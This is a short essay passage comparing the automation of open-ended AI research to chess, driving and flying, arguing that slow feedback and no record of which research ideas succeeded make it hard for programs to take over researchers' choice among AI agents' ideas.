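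Open-ended AI research doesn't closely match chess, driving or flying. It resembles chess in that companies can remove people whenever they like and have a strong incentive to do so. But it may take months to find out whether an idea is good, and researchers can't limit the situations that will come up, as Waymo can by restricting its cars to certain streets. Researchers increasingly choose which of the agents' ideas to pursue, much as the human player in centaur chess chose among moves suggested by programs. A program eventually took over that choice in chess, but it could learn from the results of a huge number of finished games, and nobody has a comparable record of which research ideas turned out to be good.
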